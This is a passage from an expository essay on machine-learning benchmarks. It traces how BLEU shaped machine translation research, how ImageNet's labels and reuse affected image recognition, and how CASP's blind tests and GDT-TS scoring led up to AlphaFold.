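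Mathur and colleagues then compared pairs of translation systems. When BLEU showed a statistically significant difference of up to three points between two systems, people saw no significant difference in quality in more than half of the cases. At three to five points, people still judged about a quarter of the pairs equally good. Mathur and colleagues concluded that the gains of one or two points reported in most published work were real improvements about half the time.

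The human judgments were not very good either. Freitag and colleagues, at Google, hired six professional translators for each language pair to reassess the top entries from WMT's 2020 competition. The translators read whole documents and marked every error, up to five per segment. The penalty was 5 points for a major error, usually 1 for a minor one, and 25 for a garbled segment. Three translators marked each of 1,418 English-to-German and 2,000 Chinese-to-English segments.

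The new rankings were very different from WMT's. For English to German, WMT's raters had ranked a human translation last of ten because linguists had deliberately paraphrased it, making it far from literal. The professionals ranked it third, behind two other human translations and ahead of every machine. For Chinese to English, WMT's crowd workers had ranked a professional's translation last of the nine they rated, and their ranking correlated negatively with the professionals'.

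Some of the disagreement between BLEU and human scores that earlier studies blamed on BLEU was probably the raters' fault. For English-to-German systems, the average correlation of automatic metrics with human scores rose from 0.54 to 0.88 when professionals supplied the human scores. For a group of simple metrics that includes BLEU, agreement improved for English to German but fell for Chinese to English, but both changes are uncertain because there were so few systems.

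In the same data, the average rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.12 when Freitag and colleagues added human translations to the English-to-German systems. The professionals clearly rated the human translations higher, and the metrics did not. In 2002, BLEU's most impressive feature had been its ability to distinguish human from machine translations. By 2020, machine translations were close enough to human ones that the automatic metrics, on average, could no longer do this.

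### What researchers did with the score

The warnings had very little effect. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) reviewed 769 papers published at the field's leading conferences between 2010 and 2020, all of which compared at least two translation systems. Of these, 98.8% used BLEU, and 74.3% used it without any other metric or human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020, 82.1% relied on BLEU alone.

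Other research practices also got worse. The share of papers with a significance test, which checks whether a difference could be due to chance, peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. Few papers before 2015 copied a competing system's BLEU score from an earlier paper instead of running the system again, but nearly 40% did in 2019 and 2020.

Copied scores are a problem because BLEU depends on how a researcher prepares the text. Marie and colleagues took one system's Chinese-to-English output and changed only details such as capital letters, punctuation and how a program splits the text into words. The score ranged from 36.6 to 39.5, a larger difference than most papers report as progress. Among the papers from 2019 and 2020, 38.5% also compared systems that had not used identical data, so a reader could not tell whether a new method or different data had raised the score, and 38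 papers (17.4%) made all of these mistakes.

Marie and colleagues counted at least 108 new metrics from the same decade, all supposedly better than BLEU, and 89% of them never appeared in another translation paper at these conferences. One exception was chrF, which matches runs of characters instead of words and so gives partial credit for the right word with a different ending. In WMT's 2020 Japanese-to-English task, one system beat another by 1.1 BLEU points, a statistically significant margin. But the other system scored very slightly higher on chrF, and human judges also put it first.

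Marie and colleagues suspect that people kept using BLEU because they wanted to compare their results with earlier work and felt they knew what a BLEU point meant. Reviewers also enforced its use. In 2017 one was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported a rival metric and no BLEU score. A researcher had little to gain by switching alone, even if nearly everyone would have been better off switching together.

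The survey covers only one family of conferences, and it assumes that a paper which doesn't mention a significance test didn't run one. It also found one improvement, which is that researchers compared their work against stronger systems at the end of the decade than at the start.

### What BLEU pushed aside

Rule-based translation is the method that BLEU treated most unfairly. Rule-based systems use dictionaries and grammar rules written by experts. Statistical systems learn from existing translations which phrases usually correspond, and so tend to reproduce the wording that human translators use. Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, a commercial rule-based system, with two statistical systems on the proceedings of the European Parliament. They had weakened one of the statistical systems by training it on 1/64 of the available data, until its BLEU score was only slightly above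 Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system, and BLEU turned out to have vastly underestimated Systran. (The statistical systems had learned from the same parliament's proceedings, which must have helped them to match the references.)

But people eventually turned against rule-based systems too. Mathur and colleagues report that strong rule-based entries may explain BLEU's low correlations at WMT from 2006 to 2012. By 2016 only a few such systems still competed, and human judges mostly preferred the statistical ones. BLEU may have sped up the decline by a few years. Rules may still be useful for languages with little text to learn from. The program in Machine Translate's *WMT26* includes an entry from the rule-based project Apertium for Northern Sámi, a language of northern Scandinavia.

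BLEU probably did not cause the long delay in neural translation. Spanish researchers trained small neural networks on toy translation problems in 1997, but the field dropped the idea before BLEU existed and did not return to it until about 2013. The delay more likely came from too little computing power and too little data, as in speech recognition.

BLEU also registered the gains from neural translation. In 2014 researchers at Google announced that their neural system had a higher BLEU score than a standard statistical one, and the field switched within a few years. Kocmi (2022), in *MT Evaluation*, gives BLEU's average correlation with human judgment at WMT as 0.84 in 2015, when neural systems were just arriving, 0.96 in 2018, when they dominated, and 0.84 in 2020. Outliers probably inflate these figures, but nothing in them suggests that BLEU held neural translation back. Reiter worried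 in 2018 that BLEU might be unfair to neural systems, but the established metric probably sped up the change, as in speech recognition.

Research on context beyond the sentence is a more plausible loss. The correct German translation of "it" depends on the gender of the noun that "it" refers to, which is often in an earlier sentence. Getting the pronoun right changes only one word, so it barely raises a BLEU score. Human evaluation often missed these errors too, because raters frequently saw isolated sentences. In 2018 a group at Microsoft claimed that its Chinese-to-English system had matched human quality on news, but professional translators in later studies could still tell the difference. BLEU was not the only obstacle, though, since the systems of the 2000s could hardly have used a whole document.

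Callison-Burch and colleagues named two more lines of work that had failed to raise BLEU and that they thought human judges should re-evaluate: adding grammatical structure, and working out which sense of an ambiguous word the author intended. The researchers who had reported the failure with word senses reported gains two years later, on BLEU and other metrics.

The best evidence that the field lost good ideas because of BLEU comes from the pairs of systems that Mathur and colleagues examined. When two systems' BLEU scores did not differ significantly, people still preferred one of the systems half the time. A researcher who kept only the changes that raised BLEU, as in Bourlard's complaint about the word error rate, would have discarded some real improvements. However, these were finished systems from different teams, not successive versions of one system, so the share of good changes that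 developers discarded could be quite different.

Despite these losses, BLEU let anyone with a test set check an idea in minutes. Callison-Burch and colleagues, who criticized the metric, still approved of using it to track changes to a single system, to compare similar systems, and to tune them until something better came along.

### Learned metrics and language-model judges

Better metrics than BLEU now exist. Learned metrics, such as COMET, are neural networks trained on people's ratings of earlier translations to predict how a person would rate a new one. Because these networks compare meanings, the output doesn't need to use the reference's exact words, and "medicine" in place of "drug" should lower the score only slightly. Freitag and colleagues found that metrics based on this kind of network could agree with professional translators better than crowd workers did. More recently, researchers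 have asked large language models to judge translations by marking errors as a professional would or by choosing the better of two.

The new metrics share a weakness with BLEU, which developers in the 2000s used both to tune their systems and to compare them. Today a system can generate many translations of a sentence, score them with a learned metric, and output the one with the highest score. If a competition then ranks systems with a similar metric, this system has an unfair advantage, because it has already selected for high scores, including those the metric gives by mistake. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned of this and said that the official ranking would be based on human evaluation.

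This practice has since become more elaborate. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly asks a language model to refine its translation and keeps all the versions. Language models then compare the versions in pairs, and the system selects the one with the most votes. On the 2025 test data this worked clearly better than scoring each version separately. Because language models help choose the translation, another language model may not be an independent judge of it.

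Learned metrics also depend on the languages they were trained on. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, conclude that linguistic diversity is still a challenge for these metrics and that human reference translations still help. The papers at WMT in 2026 include one on metrics that score some writing systems unfairly because of how they split up text, another on gender bias, and an audit of how metrics treat words that a translation omits or adds, such as the missing "not". But the organizers of the 2026 metrics evaluation reported that small, openly available models can compete with the best at evaluating translation quality.

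WMT itself still relies on people for its official results, at considerable cost. In 2025 it evaluated 60 systems and had 30 language pairs, but people judged translations for only half of the pairs. Its description of the 2026 task again specifies human evaluation (WMT, 2026).

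## Image recognition and ImageNet

For most of the 2010s, researchers measured progress in image recognition on one collection of photographs, ImageNet. They scored each system by the share of images it labeled wrongly. The benchmark's problems come mostly from the images and their labels, whereas BLEU's come mostly from its formula.

### Collecting a million labeled photographs

Image collections before ImageNet were small. Caltech 101, from 2004, covered 101 categories, and researchers usually trained their systems on 15 to 30 images of each. PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest that began in 2005, had 20 categories. Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues released ImageNet in 2009 and wanted it to cover most of the nouns in English. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*.

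The categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, in which a whippet is a kind of dog. For each category, ImageNet's creators sent its names to several image search engines, along with variants such as "whippet dog" and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The category they searched for became each image's proposed label. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then saw a definition of the category and a grid of candidate images, and picked the ones that contained the object. The creators kept an image if a convincing majority of workers picked it.

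The ImageNet contest ran every year from 2010 to 2017, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, and its main task used 1,000 of ImageNet's categories. From 2012, teams had about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images with public labels, while the organizers withheld the labels of another 100,000 test images. In 2012 the organizers also replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and 120 of the 1,000 categories are now dog breeds.

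Each photograph has one official label, but many photographs show several things. The organizers therefore let a system give five labels per image and counted it right if any of them matched. If $d_{ij}$ is 0 when the $j$-th label for image $i$ is correct and 1 when it is not, the top-5 error over $N$ images is

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{j} d_{ij}$$

Top-5 error can produce odd results. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a photograph labeled "miniature schnauzer". A system that answers "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" is counted as right. One that answers "standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign, Irish terrier" is counted as wrong, although all five answers are reasonable for a dog sitting in a street. The organizers had also tried counting only the first answer, and penalizing a system more for confusing a dog with a ship than for confusing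 two breeds. All three measures ranked the teams in the same order, so from 2012 the organizers used only top-5 error.

### AlexNet

In 2010 a team from NEC and two American universities won with an error of 28.2%. In 2011 a team led by Xerox's European laboratory won with 25.8%. Both teams described each image by features that people had designed, such as the directions of the edges in each small patch, and passed these features to support vector machines, which look for the boundary that separates two classes of examples by the widest margin. These machines had displaced neural networks in the 1990s. They did about as well as neural networks on the small datasets of the time, and their training always reached the best solution, whereas a neural network could get stuck at a poor one.

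In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, and won with 16.4%. The other five teams had errors between 26.2% and 34.5%. (The more familiar figure of 15.3% comes from a version that had also trained on other ImageNet images.)

AlexNet closely resembled a network that LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs had built in 1989 to read handwritten ZIP codes. Both learned their image filters from labeled examples. AlexNet had some new techniques, including dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. But scale probably made most of the difference. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable weights and trained on graphics chips, with about 20 times as many images as MNIST has. Each of its color photographs contained about 190 times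 as many numbers as an MNIST digit. In 1989 nobody had that many labeled photographs, or a computer that could have trained a network on them.

The contest changed researchers' minds within a year. In 2013, 24 teams took part, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used convolutional networks. The winning error was 11.7% that year and fell to 3.57% by 2015. Newcomers could also compete. Andrew Howard, a consultant working alone, had an error of 13.6% in 2013, while a team from IBM and the University of Illinois had 20.7%.

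Neural networks would probably have returned to favor even without ImageNet. Speech recognition was switching to them around the same time, and a Swiss group had won a contest on German traffic signs with convolutional networks in 2011. The ImageNet contest shortened the argument over them. Skeptics could hardly say that the Toronto team had chosen easy data or weak rivals, because the organizers had withheld the answers and several leading groups had entered.

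ImageNet's size also helped bring neural networks back into favor. A network with 60 million weights would have had little chance on Caltech 101, which had 15 to 30 training images per category. Small datasets may therefore have helped keep neural networks out of favor. This fits Dotan and Milli's hypothetical case, in which a small benchmark hides the merits of a method that needs a lot of data.

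### One label per photograph

Once networks became good at ImageNet, researchers started to ask what its labels meant. The crowd workers had only confirmed or rejected a proposed label, without knowing what the other categories were. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a worker shown a photograph of one breed with the name of a similar breed would probably accept the label.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, had workers re-examine 10,000 validation images, this time choosing among several plausible labels. More than a fifth (2,156) showed objects from at least two categories, and in 650 of those, most workers thought the main object was not the one ImageNet had labeled. This is consistent with Russakovsky and colleagues' finding of only five wrong labels in 1,500 test images, because a label can be correct for something in the picture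 without being the one a person would choose.

The networks did much better on the 650 images than random guessing among the visible objects would have, so they must have learned something about how ImageNet assigns its labels. For example, a photograph labeled "pickelhaube", the spiked German helmet, often shows a military uniform more prominently. A network can learn to answer "pickelhaube" in such cases, which raises its score but may be useless on other photographs.

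Later studies mostly report top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which a system's first answer is right. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Lucas Beyer and colleagues recalculated this accuracy for well-known networks with new labels that allow several answers per image. Judged by the new labels, the original ImageNet labels are right 90.02% of the time, and the best two single networks scored slightly higher, at 90.55% and 90.54%. On the original labels, the same two networks were almost a point apart, at 88.38% and 87.55%. Most of that difference came from a better fit to ImageNet's quirks, so it would be a mistake to report it as progress.

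In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vijay Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed by hand every mistake that a few top networks still made on images with several permitted labels, where the best networks were right about 97% of the time. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were correct answers, while 40% were obviously wrong to a person. The researchers collected 68 of the worst mistakes into a separate test that a good system should get almost entirely right.

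In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2025) report three more faults: duplicate images, differences between the training and evaluation photographs, and overlaps among the 1,000 categories, which include both "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

Moritz Hardt's group has a partial defense of bad labels. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the group proved that when annotators are unreliable, the best way to rank systems is to collect one label per image. Intuitively, random errors hurt all systems about equally, and the money saved on labels buys more images. But the pickelhaube labels are wrong in a consistent way that a network can learn, so this defense may not cover them.

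### New photographs, same order

Most papers reported results on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, whose labels anyone could download, so researchers had spent years tuning their networks on the same pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, measured the effect by making a new test set. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr in the same period as the original images, gave Mechanical Turk workers the original labeling instructions, and selected 10,000 images.

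Every network did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The order hardly changed. A straight line predicted a network's new accuracy well from its old one:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

By this formula, a network that scores 60% on the old images scores 46.4% on the new ones, a drop of 13.6 points, while one that scores 80% on the old images scores 68.6% on the new ones, a drop of 11.4 points.

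Recht and colleagues divide the loss into three parts. If $L_S$ is the error on the old test images, $L_{S'}$ the error on the new ones, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ the errors on everything that the two collection procedures could have produced, then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The drop in accuracy could come from adaptive overfitting, a difference between the two sets of photographs, or chance. With 10,000 images, chance could explain about a percentage point. Adaptive overfitting should have hurt the latest networks most, since they came after the most rounds of tuning, but their accuracy fell least. That leaves the difference between the photographs, and Recht and colleagues could almost restore the original accuracies by using only the easiest of their candidate images.

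Recht and colleagues matched the old and new images by the share of workers who picked each one. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Logan Engstrom and colleagues point out that this share can't be measured exactly. Some images get a high share by luck, and a pool with many poor images will contain more of these, so the new test set was probably harder than its makers thought. If so, part of the drop in accuracy is due to how the new test set was built rather than to the networks.

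In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because researchers put test sets online and reused them thousands of times, against statistical advice. Results like these support his view that rankings carry over even when scores do not.

The best evidence for this comes from datasets that differ from ImageNet much more than Recht and colleagues' copy. Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, rebuilt ImageNet from a web collection, choosing images by their captions alone. Networks trained on ImageNet did much worse on these images. Shirali and Hardt argue that people who choose images by sight favor typical examples, such as a dog in the middle of the frame, while captions contain too little information about the picture to allow this. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, made a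 dataset that matches ImageNet in size and number of categories but is otherwise as different as possible. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by about as much as it had there.

The ImageNot comparison is strong evidence that AlexNet and its successors were real advances, but weaker evidence that the field lost nothing by organizing around ImageNet. All the designs in the comparison had succeeded on ImageNet, so it doesn't show how any methods that researchers dropped after a poor ImageNet score would have ranked. ImageNot also has as many images as ImageNet, so it too favors methods that need a lot of data.

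Hardt himself doubts that the stability will carry over to language models. Besides the problem of unknown training data, benchmarks for these models often combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models can change the order at the top.

### Photographs that nobody posted online

A ranking can also hold up but be of little use if the differences between models disappear on the tasks people care about. Early evidence suggested that ImageNet accuracy did carry over to other datasets. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 ImageNet networks on 12 other image datasets. When they kept each network's learned features fixed and trained only a new final layer, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the other datasets was 0.99. When they retrained the whole network, it was 0.96.

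In "Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?" (2019), Kornblith et al. found that several common training techniques raised ImageNet accuracy slightly but made the learned features much worse for other tasks when reused without further training. A researcher who judged these techniques by ImageNet accuracy alone would have adopted them.

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, noticed that all 12 datasets came from the web, like ImageNet. They chose six others that experts had put together for a practical purpose, and carefully tuned 19 networks on each. The networks' ImageNet accuracies ranged from 57% to 83%. For those above 70%, the table shows how much the score on each task rose for every 10 additional points on ImageNet. All tasks are scored from 0 to 100.

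| Task | Gain per 10 ImageNet points |
|---|---|
| Locating proteins in cells | 2.9 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photographs | 1.1 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.5 |
| Diagnosing disease in cassava leaves | 0.2 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.1 |
| Classifying satellite images | 0.0 |

Networks still had room to improve on the eye disease task, so the flat result can't be explained by the task being easy and every network being close to the best possible score. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the clinicians, the winners of a public competition on the same data had reached 0.936. Fang and colleagues raised the score of an older network, ResNet-50, to 0.896 by using larger images, more data and more varied training pictures. With similar changes, the deeper ResNet-152, which is about two points better on ImageNet, got 0.890. Better ImageNet designs therefore did not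 provide the improvement.

ImageNet produced its largest gains at the beginning. Replacing hand-designed features with convolutional networks improved almost every kind of image recognition, but later advances helped mainly on photographs like ImageNet's. By then, someone who wanted to diagnose eye disease would have done better to work on that problem directly. The field lost some of the effort that went into the last few points of ImageNet accuracy, though it is hard to say how many of the people who spent years on them would have worked on retinas instead.

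### Texture, shape and the visual cortex

An ImageNet score doesn't show how a network recognizes objects. Robert Geirhos and colleagues investigated this in a 2019 paper by showing people and networks images with conflicting clues, such as the shape of an airplane filled in with the texture of clocks. People mostly identified the images by shape, and networks by texture. The researchers then trained networks on a version of ImageNet with scrambled textures. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) recounts that these networks relied more on shape and handled corrupted images better.

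The finding became very influential, but the experiment has problems. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, note that texture often filled the background as well as the object, so it took up an unfair share of the image. People also answered by clicking icons that showed each object's outline, which may have biased them toward shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing texture from the background is enough to make an ordinary network look more shape-based.

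Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of clue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. With texture smoothed away, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut each image into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys small shapes, the network kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. Newer training methods raised the network's figure to 62%. The test probably favored networks, because most of the images were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified very confidently. Geirhos and colleagues seem to have been wrong about texture, but the broader point still holds, since two systems with good ImageNet scores can rely on quite different clues, and older networks depended on small details much more than people do.

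Neuroscientists had more reason to care how the networks worked. Soon after AlexNet, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that units in networks trained to recognize objects responded to images much as neurons do in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the primate visual system. More accurate networks matched the neurons better. This suggested that engineers might explain the brain as a by-product of improving their scores.

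Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy used to be better at predicting how neurons in the visual cortex respond to images. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023) reports that this trend has reversed. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues compared 135 networks with recordings from two monkeys and found that the networks with higher ImageNet accuracy predicted the neurons less well. One network with 74.3% accuracy did as well as another with 84.9%. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), Linsley, Feng and Serre put the turning point at about 70%. They also compared the parts of an image that networks rely on with the parts that people mark as important, and found that the most accurate networks had become less like people. Similarly, *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual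 similarity better?* (2022) reports that shallow networks, and networks whose training stopped early, best match people's judgments of how similar two images look.

The strongest reply comes from Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), who tested more than 600 networks on eight sets of brain recordings from monkeys and people in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*. Higher accuracy went with a better match to the brain in every region they tested. Among the 142 ImageNet-trained networks with at least 40% accuracy, the correlation was 0.67. But because that group starts at 40%, the correlation could easily hide a decline that began at 70%. The networks in this comparison had also learned from at most 1.4 million images, while some of Linsley and colleagues' had learned from far more. The two groups agree on the practical point, because Gokce and colleagues also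 found that the match levels off as networks train on more data.

They also disagree less about the remedy than it seems. Linsley and colleagues trained six networks to attend to the parts of each image that people had marked in an online game, and these networks predicted the responses of the monkeys' neurons better than any of the others. Gokce and colleagues improved the match by training networks partly on brain recordings, although this lowered their ImageNet accuracy.

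Neuroscientists' use of the score is mostly to blame for this episode. The contest's stated purpose was to label photographs so that people could search for them, and ImageNet's creators never offered it as a test of theories about the brain.

### What vision research set aside

Before ImageNet, many researchers thought of vision as working out the three-dimensional layout of a scene, the goal David Marr set in his 1982 book *Vision*. ImageNet's labels didn't record depth, so the contest gave no credit for this work. Researchers continued it anyway, and Russakovsky and colleagues mention two other benchmarks from the same years, one for three-dimensional reconstruction and another, KITTI, for computer vision in self-driving cars. Within a few years of AlexNet, researchers were applying neural networks to three-dimensional problems. In 2020, neural radiance fields, which learn a scene's three-dimensional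 form from ordinary photographs, made reconstruction one of the most active topics in the field.

Researchers returned to video even sooner. They were training large convolutional networks on it by 2014, and the ImageNet contest added a video task in 2015. Limited computing power was probably the main obstacle, since a few seconds of video contain as much data as hundreds of photographs. Learning from video without labels took longer. The 2016 paper that described a "harmful illusion" about the state of the art argued for a method of this kind, and its criticism seems more justified now than it did then. V-JEPA 2, one of the networks that Gokce and colleagues compared with the brain, learns mainly from unlabeled video.

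ImageNet's success helped revive learning without labels, because researchers could show progress on a test that everyone accepted. Beyer and colleagues list an accuracy of 76.6% on the original labels for SimCLR, a 2020 network that learned its features from unlabeled images, and 76.1% for a standard ResNet-50 trained with labels, although SimCLR's network was considerably larger.

Learning from a few examples is the clearest case of a problem that ImageNet pushed aside. Li had worked on it before building ImageNet, and Caltech 101, with its handful of training images per category, had made it a common research topic. ImageNet supplied more than a thousand images for most categories, and researchers turned to methods that could use them. The problem returned in about 2016, after a delay of about four years, when researchers at Google DeepMind made a small test from ImageNet with only one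 or five training examples for each new category. By then the field had much better tools, because networks could build on useful features from earlier training, which the methods of the 2000s had lacked.

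## Protein structure prediction and CASP

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The protein's function in a cell depends on that shape, but finding it by experiment can take years. The order of the amino acids is much easier to find because genes encode it. In 1972 the chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that this sequence alone determines the shape, and researchers have tried ever since to compute the shape from the sequence.

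In the early 1990s many researchers thought they were making fast progress, but their methods did not work on real problems. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) suggests that some of the successes were "postdictions" of structures the predictors already knew. In 1994 a group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, to find out how good the methods were. It has run every two years since.

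### Answers that nobody has published

CASP depends on blind prediction. Experimenters who expect to finish a structure soon give the organizers its sequence and keep the structure confidential until the predictions are in. The organizers post the sequence, the teams send in models, and independent assessors compare the models with the experimental result without seeing the teams' names. Under the rules for the 2026 round (CASP, 2026), assessors may not compete in the part they judge, and a team that doesn't describe its method gets no recognition and no conference talk.

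CASP is a common task like DARPA's speech competitions, with better protection against inflated scores. Nobody can train on the answers, and because each round has new proteins, nobody can tune a method on the same test for years, as researchers did with ImageNet. The drawback is that the test is small. The first sixteen rounds had 1,300 targets in total, or about 80 per round.

CASP's organizers also keep changing what they test. They made protein complexes (several chains bound together) a separate category in 2014. For the 2016 round, according to *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)*, a team of assessors checked whether models were good enough for practical uses, such as interpreting mutations and analyzing where other molecules bind. In 2022 the organizers added trial categories for RNA, for drug-like molecules bound to proteins, and for molecules with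 more than one shape. Assessors may introduce new metrics, but where possible they also calculate the old ones so that people can compare rounds.

### How GDT-TS works

CASP's best-known metric is GDT-TS, the global distance test total score, which dates from the third round in 1998. A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and looks for the best fit. It then checks the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid, or residue, and works out what percentage of these atoms are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct places. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 ångströms apart.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

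$$\text{GDT-TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

If 60% of the residues are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 92% within 4 and 98% within 8, the score is (60 + 80 + 92 + 98) / 4 = 82.5. Lupas and colleagues give a rough guide to the scale. A score of about 20 is close to random, 50 means the overall fold is right, and 70 means the model is accurate both overall and locally. Above 80 the details are increasingly right, and above 95 the model is as accurate as one built from experimental data.

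The same score can describe very different models, as the last two rows of this table show.

| Model | Within 1 Å | Within 2 Å | Within 4 Å | Within 8 Å | GDT-TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 60% | 80% | 92% | 98% | 82.5 |
| Small errors everywhere | 70% | 92% | 98% | 100% | 90 |
| A tenth of the residues badly wrong | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90 |

The model in the bottom row scores 90 because nine in ten of its residues are placed almost perfectly, though the rest are off by more than 8 ångströms. If the protein is an enzyme and the misplaced residues include its active site, where the chemistry happens, the model is useless for designing a drug that blocks the enzyme. The score also ignores the side chains, the parts of the amino acids that do most of the binding.

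This tolerance is deliberate. The obvious alternative is the root-mean-square deviation, which squares each residue's error, averages the squares and takes the square root. If a tenth of the residues were 20 ångströms off and the others perfect, the deviation would be $\sqrt{0.1 \times 20^2} \approx 6.3$ ångströms, which makes a mostly correct model look very poor. In the 1990s most models were bad, and CASP needed a metric that could distinguish a partly correct model from a completely wrong one. But the score can hide a local error, which matters more now because the remaining errors are often local.

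### Evolutionary relatives beat physics

Early on, researchers predicted protein structures in two main ways. In one, they followed Anfinsen's idea that a protein settles into its state of lowest energy, so they wrote formulas for the energy and had a computer search for the shape that minimized it. In the other, they took the known structure of an evolutionarily related protein as a template and adjusted it. This was possible because related proteins keep nearly the same shape even after their sequences have drifted far apart.

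Almost everyone did badly at the first CASP. Only template-based methods worked reliably, and minimizing the energy of a template-based model to improve it seemed to make it worse. After the second round, in 1996, the *New York Times* ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0", and one assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". Over the next three rounds, better search programs found ever more distantly related proteins to use as templates. Physical methods had some impressive successes on small proteins but didn't scale to larger ones.

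Then progress largely stopped, from about 2002 until 2016.

The solution also came from evolution. When two residues touch in a folded protein, a mutation that enlarges one may cause the protein to fall apart unless another mutation shrinks the other. Researchers can therefore line up thousands of related sequences and look for pairs of positions that change together. These pairs probably touch, and a map of which residues touch greatly narrows down the possible shapes. The idea goes back to 1994, but for years the maps were poor. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also appear to change together, although they may be far apart. Around 2010 researchers began to analyze all the pairs at once, which separated direct contacts from indirect ones much better. By 2017 neural networks could extract good maps even for proteins with few known relatives, and could estimate distances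 as well as contacts.

Physical simulation is the method that CASP's score is most likely to have pushed aside. It might have explained how a protein folds, which GDT-TS does not measure. But it was also failing at its stated aim of finding the final shape, because the energy formulas were crude and the number of possible shapes is astronomical. CASP revealed this failure, which the field would eventually have had to face anyway.

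Researchers kept working on contact maps through about fifteen years of poor results, unlike the speech recognition researchers who, Bourlard complained, abandoned whatever didn't improve the score right away. One reason may be that CASP scored contact maps in their own category, so a group could show progress on them before they improved anyone's finished structures.

However, Carlos Outeiral, who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper, thinks CASP's schedule slowed progress in the 2010s. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (2026), he writes that each group wanted to come first, so it held back its advances until the next round, and rival groups had to rediscover them independently. Without a contest, the groups would presumably still have competed, though they might have published sooner.

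### AlphaFold

In 2018 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, entered CASP for the first time and won. Its system, AlphaFold, used a convolutional network to predict the distance between every pair of residues and searched for a shape that fitted those distances. It had the best model for only about a third of the targets, but its lead over the runner-up was unusually large.

CASP probably helped to attract DeepMind. According to Sosnick and colleagues (2023) in the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, liked that the problem involves a massive search, that there were over 100,000 known structures to train on, and that success is easy to measure. Moult also said in 2026 that DeepMind picked "a good problem where they could show whether they succeeded or not". The field's experts were late to deep learning. According to Outeiral, almost nobody in structural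 biology was using it in the modern sense before 2018, six years after AlexNet.

AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, had a new design. Given a sequence, it first searches databases for related sequences and aligns them. A network called the Evoformer then updates the aligned sequences together with a table that has an entry for every pair of residues. It uses the sequences to estimate which residues are close, and that estimate changes which sequences it weights most heavily. After many rounds, a second network, the structure module, converts the result into atom positions. The system then feeds its output back in as input and repeats the process several times. It also estimates how accurate each part of the predicted structure is.

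The main change from 2018 was that DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 end to end, adjusting all its parts together to make the final structure as accurate as possible. The earlier system had learned to predict distances, and a separate procedure then built a structure from them. The distances were a stand-in for the structure, and predicting them more accurately does not always produce a better structure.

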